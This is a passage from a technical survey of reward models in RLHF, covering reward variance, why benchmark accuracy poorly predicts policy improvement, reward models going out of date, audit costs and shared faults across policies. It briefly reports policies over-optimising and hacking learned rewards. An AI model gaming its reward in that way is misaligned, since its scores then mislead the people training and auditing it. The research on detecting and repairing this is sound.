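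Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance of a score from the mean over the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

variance^(−1/3)

In the example, the first variance is 1,600 times the second, so the minimum time is about 12 times as long with the second reward model. Multiplying its scores by 40 would remove this difference, which is why the researchers put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling helps much less if a reward model has large gaps only between answers that the policy almost never writes.

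For that reason, one reward model can work well for one policy and fail for another. If it gives a high score to a single good answer and the same low score to everything else, a policy that sometimes writes the good answer can learn quickly. A policy that almost never writes it gets the same low score on nearly every attempt, so training barely changes it.

The researchers tested this on Pythia 2.8B, using the public reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They fitted five reward models that ranked between 59% and 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. They also made a low-variance version of the true reward that still ranked every pair correctly. The policy improved more slowly with this version than with the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, a learned reward model could improve the policy more than the true reward did. In longer training,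 policies with learned rewards levelled off sooner and could get worse, so accuracy still matters. When the researchers trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, the best reward model varied from policy to policy.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of a single error also depends on the policy. In the paper's example, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and the rest −1. If the policy writes the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, training first shifts the policy toward the mediocre answer, and progress stalls there. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 avoids this delay. The error helps more when the policy initially writes the best answer less often.

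They then trained each of four language models with 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They predicted improvement somewhat better by ignoring ranking errors among answers that score below the policy's average. But that average must be calculated from samples of the policy's answers, so developers must recalculate this measure for each new policy.

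### Training a fresh policy on an old reward

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied the kind of failure seen in the Atari game. One of its tasks was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The researchers trained a first policy alongside the reward model and used that policy's behaviour for the comparisons. They then froze the reward model and trained new policies on it from random starting points. For each setting, they fitted ten reward models and trained five new policies on each.

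Giving the first policy more training between rounds of comparisons improved it but made the new policies worse, even though the number of comparisons stayed the same. The researchers suggest that a well-trained policy produces mostly good behaviour, so the comparisons include little of the clumsy behaviour a new policy starts with. In a simpler task, giving the first policy more training didn't noticeably worsen the problem, and averaging five reward models prevented the failures.

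*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) had more success. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, new policies trained on its repaired rewards did nearly as well as possible. But in glucose monitoring, performance fell when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

The failure that McKinney and colleagues report is less likely with a language-model policy, because such a policy starts from a capable model rather than from random behaviour. The more likely problem is that a better policy writes answers unlike those in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

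### Why the fit goes out of date

Suppose answers get better up to 200 words and worse after that, and a reward model can only reward or penalise length. If it is trained on comparisons of answers between 50 and 150 words long, it correctly learns to reward length. A policy trained against it may soon write 300-word answers, for which the reward model should penalise length. More comparisons in the 50 to 150 word range wouldn't correct this.

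Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if a reward model can't match people's preferences exactly, the best fit depends on which answers people compared. Fitting it to comparisons of the first policy's answers therefore gives the wrong result for a later policy, even with unlimited data.

New human comparisons would solve the problem, but they are slow and expensive to collect, so the researchers reweight the old ones. A pair counts for more if the current policy is more likely than the first policy to write its two answers. They refit the reward model with these weights, continue training the policy, and repeat. In summarisation with Pythia 1B, this raised the win rate against the dataset's summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, with a public Skywork reward model as judge.

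Most of that gain may come from moving the reference policy for the KL penalty to the latest policy, which the method also does each round. In a separate single run, the win rate was 59.6% for ordinary PPO, 67.5% when only the reference moved, and 71.7% for the full method. The researchers also flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, so a pair that the new policy makes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely counts only about 1.1 times as much. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for reweighting, though the explanation of why reward models go out of date doesn't depend on it.

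A reward model can also fail to transfer because the new task involves different preferences. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained strong reward models on a weaker model's labels. One method did very well on PKU-SafeRLHF but transferred negatively to Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, although both datasets concern safety.

### The cost of keeping a reward model current

Training teams deal with this by repeating the whole process. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes a loop in which developers fit a reward model to comparisons, train the policy against it, then sample new pairs from that policy for people to judge. The paper names Claude and the Llama series as systems trained this way.

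*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation tends to decrease with each round, but the gains also shrink. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far training could go, while other starting points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

Frequent refreshing doesn't have to take more labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the reward model and the policy continually as new choices arrive, and select pairs the reward model is uncertain about. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched ordinary offline training on 200,000. At two minutes a label, that would be under 670 hours instead of about 6,700. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold saving at a million labels.

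Continual updating makes auditing harder, however, because each update replaces the reward model that people checked. Some checks are quick to repeat. Malik and colleagues report that their benchmark takes about 8 minutes for a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model. Developers can also save their edited answers and successful attacks to run again. But they still need people to judge the new policy's answers. If a full audit takes 1,000 hours and each later policy needs 600 hours of new checking, five policies take 3,400 hours instead of 5,000. Reuse then saves about a third of the work, compared with four-fifths if the first audit had remained valid.

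Monitoring can show when a new check is due. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement between judges, and answers with unusually high rewards but little independent support. It also recommends versioning everything that affects the score, including prompts, rubrics and thresholds.

### Filtering data and comparing versions

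Developers filter data by sampling several answers to each prompt, ranking them with the reward model, and training on the best. This is best-of-N sampling with the results saved, so the reward model's benchmark accuracy should be a fairly good guide to how well the filtering works. A fault in the reward model may remain in the saved answers after developers replace it, which OpenAI suspected had happened with its goblins.

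Comparing versions seems the simplest use, because the arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels if both versions answer the same prompts. But Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they were built on, or from related models. When reward models scored eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, the reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen each ranked their own family's answers higher than the other reward models did. Even a slight bias matters here, because many differences between versions are also slight. A developer who moves from Llama to Qwen and judges the change with a Llama-based reward model could therefore underrate the new version.

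Developers also cannot use a reward model to fairly evaluate a policy trained against it, because over-optimisation inflates the score. To compare two versions of a policy, they need a scorer that was not used to train either one.

### One fault in many policies

Suppose each reward model has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault that its audit misses. If five policies each have their own reward model, and the faults are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one reward model is faulty, but only a 0.001% chance that all five are. If the policies share one reward model, there is a 10% chance that all five train on the same fault. The expected number of policies exposed to a fault is 0.5 either way. Sharing lowers that number only if developers use the time they save to audit the shared model more thoroughly. If this reduced the chance of a missed fault to 4%, the expected number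 would fall to 0.2.

A shared fault may also be harder to notice, because people often find mistakes by comparing one model with another.

A few public reward models recur throughout the research. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both used ArmoRM as the true reward, and the version of UltraFeedback that *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* used to train direct methods has ArmoRM in its name. Seven of the 21 leading entries that Malik and colleagues list in *RewardBench 2* come from Skywork, and Ackermann and colleagues used a Skywork reward model as their judge. A fault in one of these reward models could therefore affect both the training of a policy and the experiment meant to test it, though these examples don't establish how many released models depend on them.

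Using several reward models helps less if they are related. Christian and colleagues traced differences in reward models' values to the pretrained models they were built on, so an ensemble built entirely on Llama would probably share Llama's biases. Using unrelated models, however, conflicts with the advice in *RewardBench 2* to build the reward model on a model from the same family as the policy. Developers could follow that advice for training and check the results with a reward model from another family.

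### Reusing the comparisons instead

Teams that use direct methods can reuse the preference data, as can teams that follow the advice to refit a recipe. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several Tülu, Llama and Qwen models on two datasets, about 270,000 comparisons from Tülu and 80,000 from Skywork. For every starting model on which they tried each dataset alone and both together, the combination gave the best average benchmark score. The Tülu comparisons were also used to train the DPO model whose average of 60.3 was close to the best PPO result of 60.7.

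Data are easier to read than a reward model. A person can read a comparison and correct a label they disagree with, and the correction applies to every reward model or DPO policy later fitted to the data. Reading all 270,000 Tülu comparisons at one a minute would take 4,500 hours, but a random sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate the share of bad labels to within about three percentage points. Auditors could use a reward model's internal features to find the comparisons that matter most for a particular fault, as *SAFER* did for safety.

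However, an audit of the data can't reveal biases that come from the pretrained model. Comparisons also go out of date as policies improve. Shared data can spread faults just as a shared reward model can. For example, GPT-4o labelled the Tülu comparisons, so any consistent bias in its judgements could reach every model trained on them.

The comparisons also can't score a new answer. A team that trains with DPO still needs some kind of scorer to filter data, choose among samples or compare versions, and has to check that scorer on the answers it will score.
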